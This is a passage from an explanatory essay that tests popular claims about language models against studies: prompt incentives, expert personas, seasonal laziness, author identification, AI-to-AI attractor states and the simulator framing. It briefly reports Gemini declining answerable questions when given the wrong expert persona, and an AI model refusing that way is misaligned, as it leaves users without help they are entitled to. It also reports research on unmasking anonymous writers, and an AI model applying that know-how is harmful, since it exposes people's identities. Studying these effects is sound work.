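| Offer of $1 | 52.0 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| Offer of $10 | 52.6 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| Offer of $100 | 50.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 78.2 |
| Offer of $1,000 | 47.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

Offers of money barely changed ChatGPT's accuracy. Adding a single space to the end of the prompt had about the same effect. Accuracy was 78.4%, although more than 500 of the 11,000 answers changed. The smallest Llama improved by up to 11 points, so someone who tried only that model could have concluded that the trick works. But the largest Llama got worse with every offer, and lost 8 points when offered $1,000. The smallest model was also sensitive to changes unrelated to money. Turning the question into a command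 raised its accuracy by almost 8 points, and opening with "Howdy!" lowered it by 2.

The blogger minimaxir (2024) had a "strong hunch" that offering a model a tip works, and tested it on a task that is easy to score. GPT-3.5 had to write a story of exactly 200 characters, which is hard for a model that reads and writes tokens of varying length. The experiment compared 100 stories written without an incentive to 100 stories for each of 18 incentives. The rewards included $500, $100,000, world peace and a proud mother, and the penalties included fines, death and losing all one's friends.

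The results followed no clear pattern. Offers of $500 and $100,000 brought the lengths closer to 200, while $1,000 moved the average much further away. A death threat worked better in capital letters. For most of the incentives, a statistical test could not distinguish the story lengths from those without an incentive. A few passed the usual 5% threshold, but minimaxir declined to rely on them, calling that "p-hacking", which means running many tests and reporting the ones that succeed. If none of the eighteen incentives had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%.

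A second experiment measured the quality of short news articles that GPT-4 wrote, one for each of 100 combinations of reward and threat, with "no reward" and "no threat" included as options. GPT-4 also graded the articles. The highest-graded article came from a prompt that promised a proud mother and threatened the loss of a job, two incentives that had done badly in the first experiment. Another of the top articles came from the prompt with no incentive at all. With only one article per combination, the experiment could not have detected a small effect. The post describes the evidence as inconclusive but also states that "there's definitely a pattern".

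The claim that offering a model a tip makes its answers more accurate is **not supported**. It failed on ChatGPT, the system Vogel's posts were about, and on the largest Llama. Vogel's own observation was about the length of answers, which accuracy tests can't confirm or refute. The story experiment is too small to show whether threats help, though it gives no good reason to use them.

### Telling the model that it is an expert

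Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published guidance suggesting that users give the model a role, such as an expert tax analyst or a world-class Python developer. The usual reasoning is that expert writing on the web is more often correct, so prompting for an expert should improve the answers.

Testing the effect of a role requires an extra control, because any added sentence can change a model's answers, as the added space did. A difference between "You are a lawyer" and no role at all might have nothing to do with law. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) therefore wrote "You are a helpful assistant" in thirty ways. The thirty versions mean almost the same thing, so the differences among them show how much wording alone matters. They compared these with 162 other personas and with no persona, on seven models.

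Scores with the thirty neutral prompts were close to the score without any persona. Scores with the other personas varied much more, so those personas did affect the answers. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 scored 38.6 points higher with the best persona than with the worst, a person with a fascist ideology. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, average scores rose with the persona's education, from high school to college to graduate level. This is expected under the simulator framing, since a model playing a less educated character should make more mistakes.

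Asking the models to play an expert did not make them more accurate. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked all 193 prompts by accuracy on MMLU, averaged across the models, and the prompt without a persona came first. The law personas did better in their own field, ranking 75th on average over the whole exam, 44th on the humanities and 4th on the law questions. But the prompt without a persona still ranked higher on the law questions, at 2nd.

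The psychologist persona ranked 1st on psychology questions, and using no persona ranked 3rd. The health questions better show how such a gain can mislead. Using no persona ranked 1st on those, while the eleven personas with medical jobs ranked about 59th on average and 4th at best. A user can't know in advance which of the eleven will do best, so their average is a better guide to what "You are a doctor" will achieve.

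*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with six newer models from OpenAI and Google. It used the same 198 science questions as Meincke and colleagues, plus 300 harder exam questions in engineering, law and chemistry, and ran every question 25 times per prompt. On the science questions, no expert persona reliably improved any model, even when the persona's field matched the question. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", which raised its score by 9.8 points. Basil and colleagues treat this as a quirk of the model, but with dozens of comparisons it could also be due to chance.

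Five of the six models did not benefit from any expert persona on the exam questions, and there were nine significant losses. All five expert prompts raised the score of the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the engineering expert raised it by 8.9 points. These gains are weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because all five prompts were compared with the same baseline. If that baseline happened to be low, every expert would appear to help. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain.

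Personas can also make answers worse. Telling o4-mini that it was a layperson, a young child or a toddler lowered its science scores. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the role of an expert in the wrong field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.6 of the 25 runs per question, usually with the explanation that it lacked the expertise.

The claim that an expert role improves accuracy on factual questions is **not supported**. The role may still affect tone or the kind of detail in an answer, which multiple-choice tests can't measure. It may also have helped older models more. Lennart Meincke, who worked on both Wharton studies, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people assumed personas would really help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today".

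### Does GPT-4 write less in December?

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was refusing tasks or leaving them unfinished. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the change was unintentional. Some users suggested that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December.

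Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo. He repeatedly sent the model the same programming task, changing only whether the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) gave the date as May or December. In the post, which Willison quotes, Lynch reports an average length of 4,298 for the 477 May answers and 4,086 for the 477 December answers, but doesn't name the unit. A t-test, which compares two averages, put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance below 2.28 in ten million.

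The gap between the months is too small for users to notice in ordinary use, even though the p-value is tiny. For samples of this size, that p-value corresponds to a t-value of about 5.2, and multiplying by √(2/477) gives a gap of about 0.34 standard deviations. If lengths follow a bell curve, a random May answer will be longer than a random December answer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the month made no difference.

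Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, made the same point about size and said he could not reproduce the result, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* describes his statistical objection that answer lengths don't follow a bell curve, which the t-test assumes. A test without that assumption showed no significant difference between the months.

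The objection to the t-test is weaker than it sounds, because averages of 477 answers follow a bell curve quite closely even when the individual lengths don't, unless a few answers are enormously long. The failure to reproduce the result is more serious, but how much it matters depends on the number of answers. If the true gap is 0.34 standard deviations, a repeat with 50 answers per month would detect it only about 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 140 answers per month. Two careful people could therefore get different results even if Lynch was right about the gap.

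Lynch's experiment also can't show that December is special, because he compared only two months on one task, and almost any change to a prompt shifts a model's answers a little. A better test would include all twelve months, many tasks and several phrasings of the date. Luz de Araujo and Roth needed thirty versions of the helpful assistant for the same reason. If answers differed as much between May and June as between May and December, the holidays would not explain the difference.

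A 5% difference in length also wouldn't explain why ChatGPT refused tasks. A more ordinary explanation is that the model had changed. CIO Dive quotes James Zou, whose Stanford group had reported with Berkeley colleagues in July 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were getting worse at some tasks over time. Lynch's finding of shorter answers in December is one result on one task, and the claim that GPT-4 writes less in December because people do is **untested**.

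## Can a model recognise an author, and do models talking to each other drift to one theme?

Two other claims from heavy users sounded far less plausible than advice about prompts. One was that a language model can identify the author of a short passage, or at least the kind of person who wrote it. The other was that chatbots left to talk to each other always end up on the same subjects. Both are easier to check than they sound, because a guessed name is either right or wrong, and anyone can count how many conversations reach a given subject.

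### The first reports of "truesight"

Janus, Gwern and others called a model's ability to recognise an author "truesight". The post *Truesight* gives the example of a model that reads one paragraph and concludes that the author is a non-native English speaker, probably from Northern Europe, who works in finance and wrote the text on a phone. It argues that models can do this because they learn to predict the next token, and the best clue to that token is who is writing.

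A commenter under *Language Models Model Us* recalls an early demonstration by janus in which GPT-3 guessed which famous authors an unknown writer most resembled. The commenter considered this the most convincing sign that GPT-3 models the people behind a text. Someone pointed out in reply that such guesses are hard to score.

Janus's best-known demonstration had a right answer to check against. They gave the base version of GPT-4 a comment of about 300 words by Gwern, asked for the commenter's name, and read the probabilities for the next token. The model gave Gwern's name a probability of about 92%. For a comment on the same post by another researcher, Beth Barnes, it gave the right name a probability of about 6%.

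Even 6% is well above chance for one name among thousands of forum users. But two comments are weak evidence of how often the method works, and Gwern is a prolific commenter on LessWrong. A model that named him after every long comment about AI would have done just as well on the first test. Ruling that out requires testing many comments by other people and counting how often the model wrongly answers "Gwern".

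### What a text gives away about a stranger

A model can infer things about a writer it doesn't know. *Language Models Model Us* (2024), a post prompted by janus's demonstration, reports that GPT-3.5 accurately inferred demographic information about people from their essays. Staab and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2023. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues summarise that result as showing that models infer location, occupation and income from text with high accuracy. They also cite Du and colleagues, whose 2025 system extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy.

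Such figures need a baseline. If 80% of a forum's users are men, a program that always answers "man" is right 80% of the time. The same approach works less well for occupation, since no single job is that common.

The claim that models can infer a writer's attributes **held**, though the ability is less uncanny than the word "truesight" suggests. Staab and colleagues, and later Lermen and colleagues, note that a skilled investigator would pick up on the same clues. A model mainly makes the work cheap enough to do on everyone.

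### Finding one person among thousands

A combination of enough attributes can identify a person. Lermen and colleagues took 987 people whose accounts on the technology forum Hacker News linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and tested whether language models could match the accounts to the profiles again. The system answered only when its confidence was above a threshold, set so that 90% of its answers were right. It found the right account for 68.3% of people among 1,000 candidates and for 55.2% among 89,000. The researchers extrapolate to about 45% among a million. An older technique, first used to identify people from their Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

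This differs from recognising someone in a paragraph, because the models worked from summaries of everything a person had posted and relied more on what people said about themselves than on how they wrote. The system identified far more people when it had more material. In a test that matched Reddit users across film forums, it found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are likely to be easier to identify than people who are trying to hide.

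The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had memorised the forum posts during training. They argue that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the models did better when they reasoned for longer.

Gloire and Mitra (2026) used much shorter texts in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*. To guard against memorisation, they collected more than 12,000 scientific papers that had appeared after the models' documented training data ended. They gave the models only each paper's title and abstract and asked them to pick its last author from five names. Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, was right 42% of the time. Twenty researchers, who each judged five machine-learning papers, were right 11% of the time.

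The model did about twice as well as random guessing among five names, which is right 20% of the time. This is a fairer comparison than the nearly fourfold improvement over people that Gloire and Mitra report. A hundred random guesses would produce eleven or fewer correct answers only about 1% of the time, so something about the wrong candidates probably misled the people.

They also had the model make a shortlist, the smallest group of candidates that together received at least half of its total confidence. The last column of this table shows how often a random list of the same length would include the author.

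| Who shortlisted, and from which rivals | Average length, out of 5 | Included the author | Random shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, random authors | 1.82 | 84.1% | 36% |
| Model, similar authors found through Semantic Scholar | 1.95 | 61.6% | 39% |
| Model, similar authors found through OpenAlex | 2.78 | 51.5% | 56% |
| People, similar authors | 1.94 | 22.0% | 39% |

The model did very well when the rival candidates worked in other fields, but its shortlists were no better than chance against the closest rivals, which came from OpenAlex. Much of the apparent ability to recognise an author from an abstract therefore comes from matching a subject to a specialist.

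### Naming the author without a list

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, came closest to testing the claim as users had made it. They gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it, without a list of candidates, web access or other samples of the person's writing. To exclude memorised text, they used reviews that had never been public and writing that appeared online after the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

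The largest collection held 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them, Opus 5.5 for 49%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. Fable 5.2 named the right username for 31% of new Reddit comments and Opus 5.5 for 17%.

Success depended mostly on how well the model already knew the writer. Outsiders can't inspect the models' training data, so Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its familiarity with a name from 0 to 3 without showing it any text. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3, and none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it identified 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the previous year, 13% for users with 1 to 50 posts and 2% for users with none. Gwern was therefore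 an especially easy first test, having published online under one name for many years.

This also weakens Lermen and colleagues' argument from reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped most with people the model knew only slightly. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated "a little familiar", accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest, but for very familiar accounts it stayed near 90%. Reasoning can apparently help a model recall people it only partly remembers, so an improvement with reasoning doesn't show that memory is unimportant.

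Fable 5.2 also named the author more often when the story was longer, with 13.8% of 29 stories under 500 words and 43.3% of 30 stories over 4,000 words. Those samples are small, and the longer stories may be by better-known writers.

The models' stated confidence helped separate correct answers from wrong ones. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time overall. It reported a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of the texts, and was right on 87% of those, compared with about 7% of the rest. Someone using the model to unmask people could discard the answers below 25% confidence and still keep about four-fifths of the correct ones.

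Desai and colleagues ran two tests that help to separate a writer's subject from their style. In the first, Opus 5.5 saw part or all of 34 recent papers on language processing. It named one of the authors 12% of the time from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. The increase from abstract to full text is hard to interpret, because the researchers asked who works on the problem when they gave the shorter inputs, but who wrote the paper when they gave the full text.

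In the second test, another model reworded the texts to hide the author's style while keeping the content. On a smaller set of private reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%. On papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. Wording seems to matter more for identifying a reviewer than for identifying a paper's author, since the paper's topic and results remain after rewording.

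The results for AI-written texts were similar. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so these companies' models remain easy to tell apart even though they often produce the same ideas. But the three rarely recognised models from other companies, and Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. All three attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues connect this with reports that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, though a detector that defaults to a familiar name would make some of the same mistakes.

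The claim that a model can name the author of a short text held up for many people who have published a great deal, but rarely for anyone else. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 five times on each of 281 Reddit comments by users entirely unknown to the model. It named the right author all five times for 0.4% of the comments.

The explanation in *Truesight* has some support. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained separate GPT-2 models from scratch, each on the works of one author. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by others, so next-token prediction alone is enough to pick up a writer's style. Because each model was trained on only one author, the experiment leaves **untested** whether a general model works out who is writing and uses that to predict the text. Any difference between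 base models and assistants is also untested, because janus used a base model and Desai and colleagues used finished assistants.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

The second claim came from people who connected chatbots to each other and watched. In 2024 a website called "infinite backrooms" published long conversations between copies of Claude with no person taking part. Users also posted excerpts from Claude's stranger conversations on X, without saying how many conversations had gone the same way. Anthropic later cited three such posts as examples of a pattern it had measured itself.

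Those measurements are in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic's report on the model's tests and risks. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the two soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It differs from the recurring endings that janus found within single answers because it develops over many turns.

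Anthropic also counted words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, about 96 times per conversation on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The folded-hands emoji appeared in 42.5% of the conversations. One conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji.

Later accounts overstated the result. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* reports that about 100% of open-ended conversations reach the state, and a 2026 study of conversations between models puts it at more than 90%. In the system card, 90% to 100% is the share of conversations that turned to consciousness near the start. The card gives the share that reached the spiritual stage only as "most".

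The set-up also made the outcome more likely, because two AI systems with no task and complete freedom have little in common except being AI systems. In a variant where the models could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, once they had discussed philosophy and exchanged thanks but before they reached the spiritual stage. This final stage may therefore occur only when neither model can leave the conversation.

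More surprisingly, Claude also reached the state in conversations that had a purpose. In automated safety tests, Anthropic gave it particular tasks or roles, some of them harmful, and it reached the state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and Claude began by describing a darknet network with encrypted dead drops and ended with verse about a gateless gate. A summary of Luisa Rodriguez's interview with the Anthropic researcher Kyle Fish also reports that the state appeared in conversations that began as adversarial.

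The card doesn't give the number of interactions behind the 13% figure or the rule for deciding that a conversation had reached the state. In another experiment in the same card, the auditor was a version of Claude. If that was also true here, the 13% would still describe Claude talking to Claude.

The observation **held** for copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other with no task, according to evidence from Anthropic, which makes the model. Anthropic says it has seen the same state in other Claude models, but the system card gives no counts for them.

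### Do other models end up in the same place?

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba and Nvidia debate twenty controversial topics for twenty turns. One side argued for a position and the other against it, and the two sides were either copies of one model or different models. Ko and Geiping converted every reply to an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, which leaves mostly differences in how a model argues.

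When each model debated itself, the different models' replies started close together and then moved apart, each model's towards its own region. The pattern held when the researchers stopped assigning sides and when they repeated some debates with different random seeds.

But their main measure of this separation is flawed. They take the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, and divide it by the spread of the model's own final replies. Every model scores above 1, which they interpret as separation, but the score can't fall below 1. Suppose two models behave identically, and each ends half of its debates at −1 on some scale and half at +1. Each has a spread of 1. Half of the pairs between them are 0 apart and half are 2 apart, so the average squared distance is 2, which makes the score 2 as well. The reported scores run from 1.50 to 4.08,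 and four of the eight are below 2.

The models' replies are better evidence. Ko and Geiping had another language model score them from 0 to 1 on several traits. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, scoring 0.33 against 0.12 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Grok 4.1 argued the most and agreed the least. Nvidia's Nemotron agreed forcefully and almost constantly with its partner.

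These are differences of manner. Ko and Geiping chose the topics, so the debates can't show what the models would have talked about if left to choose. They cite a 2026 project by Bricknell that mapped such states in several families of models. It found distinct clusters of endings in DeepSeek-V3, and a conversation's opening predicted which cluster it would reach. This is some evidence that conversations don't all end up in the same state, even within one model.

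The general claim therefore held in a narrower form. Copies of one model do settle into habits of their own, and for Claude those can include a subject they keep returning to. These debates did not test whether chatbots from different companies would all drift to the same subject if nobody gave them one.

### Why would a conversation drift?

The best-known explanation for the drift is a feedback loop, in which a slight lean grows because each reply builds on text that already has it. Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) compares the conversations to a chain of AI-made copies of an image that ends in caricature. If each reply increased a subject's share of the text by a tenth, a subject that started at 2% would reach about 35% after thirty replies. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an interviewer put this explanation to Anthropic researchers. One of them had spent a night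 reading the transcripts and was startled by how alike they were.

If the explanation is right, changing a model's partner should change where the conversation goes, and Ko and Geiping's mixed debates fit this prediction. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. Ko and Geiping also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which a model paraphrased its own paraphrases until it was alternating between two versions, which shows that feedback can produce stable endings in text unrelated to spirituality.

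Another result shows that the loop does not always amplify a lean. When Ko and Geiping's models discussed a topic without assigned sides, their opinions settled at a steady level instead of becoming more and more extreme.

Feedback also does not explain why Claude leans towards the spiritual in particular. Anthropic says that the state emerged without intentional training for it, but it may be a side effect of training Claude to be warm and curious. Other suggestions are that Claude drifts away from its assistant persona in long conversations, or that it follows a script about wise machines that it learned from science fiction. All of these explanations are conjecture. When Anthropic showed Claude the transcripts, Claude called them joyous and said that the conversations should continue, but its judgement of the finished text is not evidence of what produced it.

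The feedback loop explanation of spiritual bliss is untested. A direct test would give Claude the same opening with three kinds of partner: another copy of itself, a different model, and a program that sends the same bland reply every time. If Claude still reached Sanskrit and silence with the bland program, the partner's enthusiasm could not be the cause.

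## Does a language model simulate characters?

One guess about Claude's spiritual conversations was that Claude had drifted away from its assistant persona. That is possible only if the assistant is a role and the model can also play others. Janus made the general case for this view, called the simulator framing, in 2022.

Janus compared a language model to the laws of physics. The laws determine everything that happens when a student sits an exam, but a wrong answer reflects the student's knowledge. Janus argued that the trained network is likewise a set of rules for continuing text, the prompt is a starting situation, and the characters in the text are simulated by applying the rules. A character may have aims or false beliefs. The same network will continue a detective's lines and a murderer's lines in one scene, so neither character's aims are the network's own.

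Janus argued mainly that base models simulate characters, and left open how RLHF would change this. People now mostly apply the idea to finished assistants, which is a bigger claim.

### What would count against the framing?

An early objection was that a network may compute its next token by methods that look nothing like simulating a person. Defenders replied that the framing describes how the text unfolds, not what happens inside the network. The reply is fair, but it makes the framing harder to test, as a formula can show. Suppose a model with prompt x first picks a character c and then writes what that character would write. The probability of an answer y is then

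P(y|x) = Σ P(c|x)·P(y|x,c),

summed over all characters. Any model whatsoever fits this formula. For each possible answer, we can invent a character who always gives it, and let the model pick that character as often as it gives the answer. A model that answers 97 in 70% of runs becomes a model that plays a devotee of 97 in 70% of runs. The formula says something about the world only if we identify the characters before we look at the output.

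Three narrower statements can turn out false:

- A prompt that implies a different kind of writer or speaker changes the output in roughly the way a different real source would.
- While the text leaves several characters or answers possible, the model has not settled on one of them.
- After post-training, the assistant is still one character among the many that the model can produce.

### Does the implied source change the answer?

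Assigning a persona to a model clearly has some effect. In an experiment by Luz de Araujo and Roth, models told that they were less educated scored lower on exams. It is harder to determine whether such effects follow rules that hold for new questions.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a statement about a person changes a model's choice between answers A and B. The prompts came in pairs that differed in one such statement, for example a high or low tolerance for risk. The effect was measured in log odds, the natural logarithm of A's probability divided by B's. If a statement raises A from 50% to 73%, the log odds rise from 0 to 1. The study covered 57 attributes in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair consisting of a base model and a post-trained version of it.

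Under the simplest rule, post-training multiplies every persona effect by the same number. With one such number fitted for each pair of base and trained models, the base model's effects accounted for 62% to 79% of the trained model's effects, measured by squared size, on questions left out of the fitting. Effects taken directly from a different trained model accounted for a median of 47%. An assistant's reactions to a persona therefore come largely from its own base model, as we would expect from the simulator framing.

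Training changed the effects unevenly, though. Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-3 strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the difference between male and female personas in all three tasks. Giving each combination its own multiplier improved predictions for new questions by 3.1 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 1.3 points in Qwen2.5. The other five pairs showed no reliable gain.

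These multipliers carried over poorly to other models. Zhou and colleagues tried 42 transfers from one pair to another, adjusting only the overall strength, and in 40 of them the borrowed pattern predicted worse than the single multiplier. Rewording the prompt also made the predictions worse, and in all six pairs tested, multipliers re-estimated on the new wording predicted better than the old ones. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt often did little harm. A person's opinions don't depend much on how somebody else describes that person, so this sensitivity to wording is some evidence against the idea that the prompt merely selects a person whom the model then simulates.

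The claim that a model's output depends on the implied source of the text held up in testing. Persona statements changed answers more than irrelevant sentences did, and their effects on one set of questions helped predict their effects on another. The claim is less useful in practice than it sounds, because researchers have to measure the effects again for each model and each wording.

### How closely do simulated people match real ones?

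Researchers already use personas in place of survey respondents, so it matters whether the personas' answers are accurate as well as consistent. A description of a person can help a model predict that person's answers only to the extent that it determines them.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated that limit using ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony and had given facts about themselves. In a regression, the facts about the raters explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings, while differences between the texts explained up to about 70%.

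By contrast, the same kind of regression explained 72% of the variation in how 2,728 Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. That survey had asked about attitudes and behaviour as well as age and gender, and American voters had become predictable. Demographic facts are far less useful for predicting whether somebody will find an email rude.

Hu and Collier added the raters' personas to the prompts of six large models, with mixed results. On one set of toxicity ratings, personas raised the share of variation that Llama 2's base model explained from 17% to 40%, but lowered GPT-4's from 56% to 53%. GPT-4 still did much better without personas than Llama 2 did with them. On irony, where the raters' traits could explain about 9% of the variation, personas added about one percentage point on average.

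The most quoted result is that a 70-billion-parameter model given personas captured 81% of the variation that a regression trained on people's real answers could explain. This is impressive because the model had seen none of those answers. The share of total variation this represents depends on how much the regression could explain. It would be about 58% for a question as predictable as the 2012 vote, and about 1% for the politeness ratings, where the regression explained only 1.4%.

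A model that reacts more strongly to personas isn't necessarily more accurate. When Zhou and colleagues compared models' answers with human surveys, the trained model always reacted more strongly than its base model but could match people's answers less closely. Adjusting the temperature removed most of this loss in accuracy, but it did not correct cases where the model put groups in the wrong order, for example by making the more supportive group the less supportive one.

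The claim that language models given personas reproduce the answers of real groups of people held up only for questions where a person's recorded traits largely determine the answer. Researchers need some real human data to identify those questions.

### Simulating the subjects or recognising the experiment

Another way to test simulated people is to repeat a famous psychology experiment on them. But training data contains descriptions of these experiments and their results, so a model can produce the expected result without simulating anyone.

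Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate the two possibilities. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant judged which line matched another in length after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about 37% of the time. Bose had five scripted participants write the same wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model answered. The prompt described this as a routine group task in one condition and as a replication of the Asch experiment in the other.

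Without the label, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed in 120 trials. With the label, it conformed in 83.3% of trials. In some replies, it gave the correct length and then switched to the group's answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed, with or without the label.

Asch's participants conformed about a third of the time. Models simulating them would have done the same, with or without the label, but none of these models did. The labelled gpt-oss conformed more than twice as often as people do, which looks more like acting out the textbook summary, in which people conform, than like reproducing how people behaved.

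Other experiments gave different patterns, as the table below shows for gpt-oss-120B. It lists the effect size for prompts without a persona, on each experiment's own scale, alongside the approximate human result.

| Experiment | Version | No label | Labelled | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (a sure option described as a gain or a loss) | textbook | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Framing | invented scenario | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
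| Anchoring (an irrelevant number pulls an estimate) | known facts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Anchoring | invented quantities | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Sunk cost (money already spent keeps a project going) | both | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Framing had a larger effect on the invented scenario than on the textbook one, which rules out simple recall of the textbook figures, though Bose used only one scenario of each kind. The anchoring result may not be a bias. When a question concerns an invented quantity, the anchor is the only number the model has, and relying on it may be sensible.

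The label may have an effect because the model recognises the experiment, or because the model is obeying, since telling it that it is in an Asch replication comes close to telling it what to do. Bose did not run the most helpful control, a false label. If gpt-oss still conformed when the prompt described the line task as an anchoring study, the name "Asch" could not be the cause. Four of the five experiments also used only gpt-oss, always at a temperature of 0.7.

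Bose's attempt to study how people overestimate agreement with their own views failed for a different reason. Each simulated participant stated a preference and guessed how many others shared it. Since the participants were all samples from one model, they showed the same lack of variety that annoys readers of model-written short stories. They agreed with one another far more than people would, which reversed the effect.

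For Asch's experiment, the claim that a model simulates the participants is **not supported**. A defender could argue that the label changed the implied source from a person looking at lines to a write-up of a famous study, and that the model simulated both correctly. But that explanation fits 0% and 83% equally well, and would also have fitted 37%, so the result isn't evidence for it.

### Twenty questions without an object

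The second narrower statement is about what a model has decided before it writes. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) illustrated it with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. An honest human player has an object in mind from the start. An ordinary chatbot has only the text so far to work from, so its statement that it has thought of an object may be false. Shanahan and colleagues describe it as holding a set of possible objects that shrinks with every answer.

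To test this, a researcher can play the game until the chatbot reveals its object, then regenerate that reply ten times. If the chatbot fixed an object at the beginning, it should name the same one each time. If it names different objects that all fit its earlier answers, it had not chosen any of them.

We can also predict how the choice should narrow. Suppose that, before any questions, the model would reveal a cat in 40% of runs, a spoon in 40% and a whale in 20%. If it keeps the choice open and answers consistently, it should say yes to "Is it an animal?" in 60% of runs. After a yes, it should reveal a cat two-thirds of the time and a whale one-third. If it then says no to "Does it live in water?", only the cat remains. A model that said yes to the animal question and then revealed a spoon would not be simulating a competent player.

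The test can wrongly suggest that the model chose an object at the start. Twenty well-chosen questions can separate about a million objects (2²⁰), so by the end of the game perhaps only one object fits the answers, and the model will name it every time even if it never chose it. The reveal should therefore come after three or four questions. Post-training also gives models favourite objects. If a tuned model would name an elephant in 90% of runs, ten regenerated reveals will all be elephants about 35% of the time. If it would name an elephant in 99% of runs, that rises to about 90%. Ten identical answers are therefore weak evidence of a hidden choice, but two different answers are good evidence against one.

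Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), ran a related quantitative experiment in *The Persona Selection Model*. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and give Claude one task for heads and another for tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers one of the tasks, such as a puzzle about dice, and avoids the other, such as planning how to poison a city's water. The message broke off just before the result of the flip, and the model continued it.

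The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each result a probability of about 50%, as a simulator of coin flips should. Post-training made one result far more likely. The finished Claude continued one version of the message with the result that led to the dice puzzle 88% of the time, and with the other result only 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides.

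The claim that a model keeps the possibilities open held up in a narrower form. It describes a base model well whenever the text leaves the matter undecided. An assistant often gives the same answer in almost every run, and in that sense it has settled on the answer before writing it. In a guessing game, a reasoning model can also write an object into its notes before the first question, which fixes the choice for as long as the system keeps those notes in the text.

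A model would count against the statement if it held a choice that its words don't show. For example, an experimenter could start many games with slightly different openings and regenerate each game many times after the same early answers. If different openings led to different objects, but all the runs from one opening agreed, the network might be fixing an object early and keeping it in its internal state. But the opening might instead make one object a strong favourite. Behaviour alone can't distinguish the two, so the experimenter would also have to look inside the network.

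### Where the assistant sits among the characters

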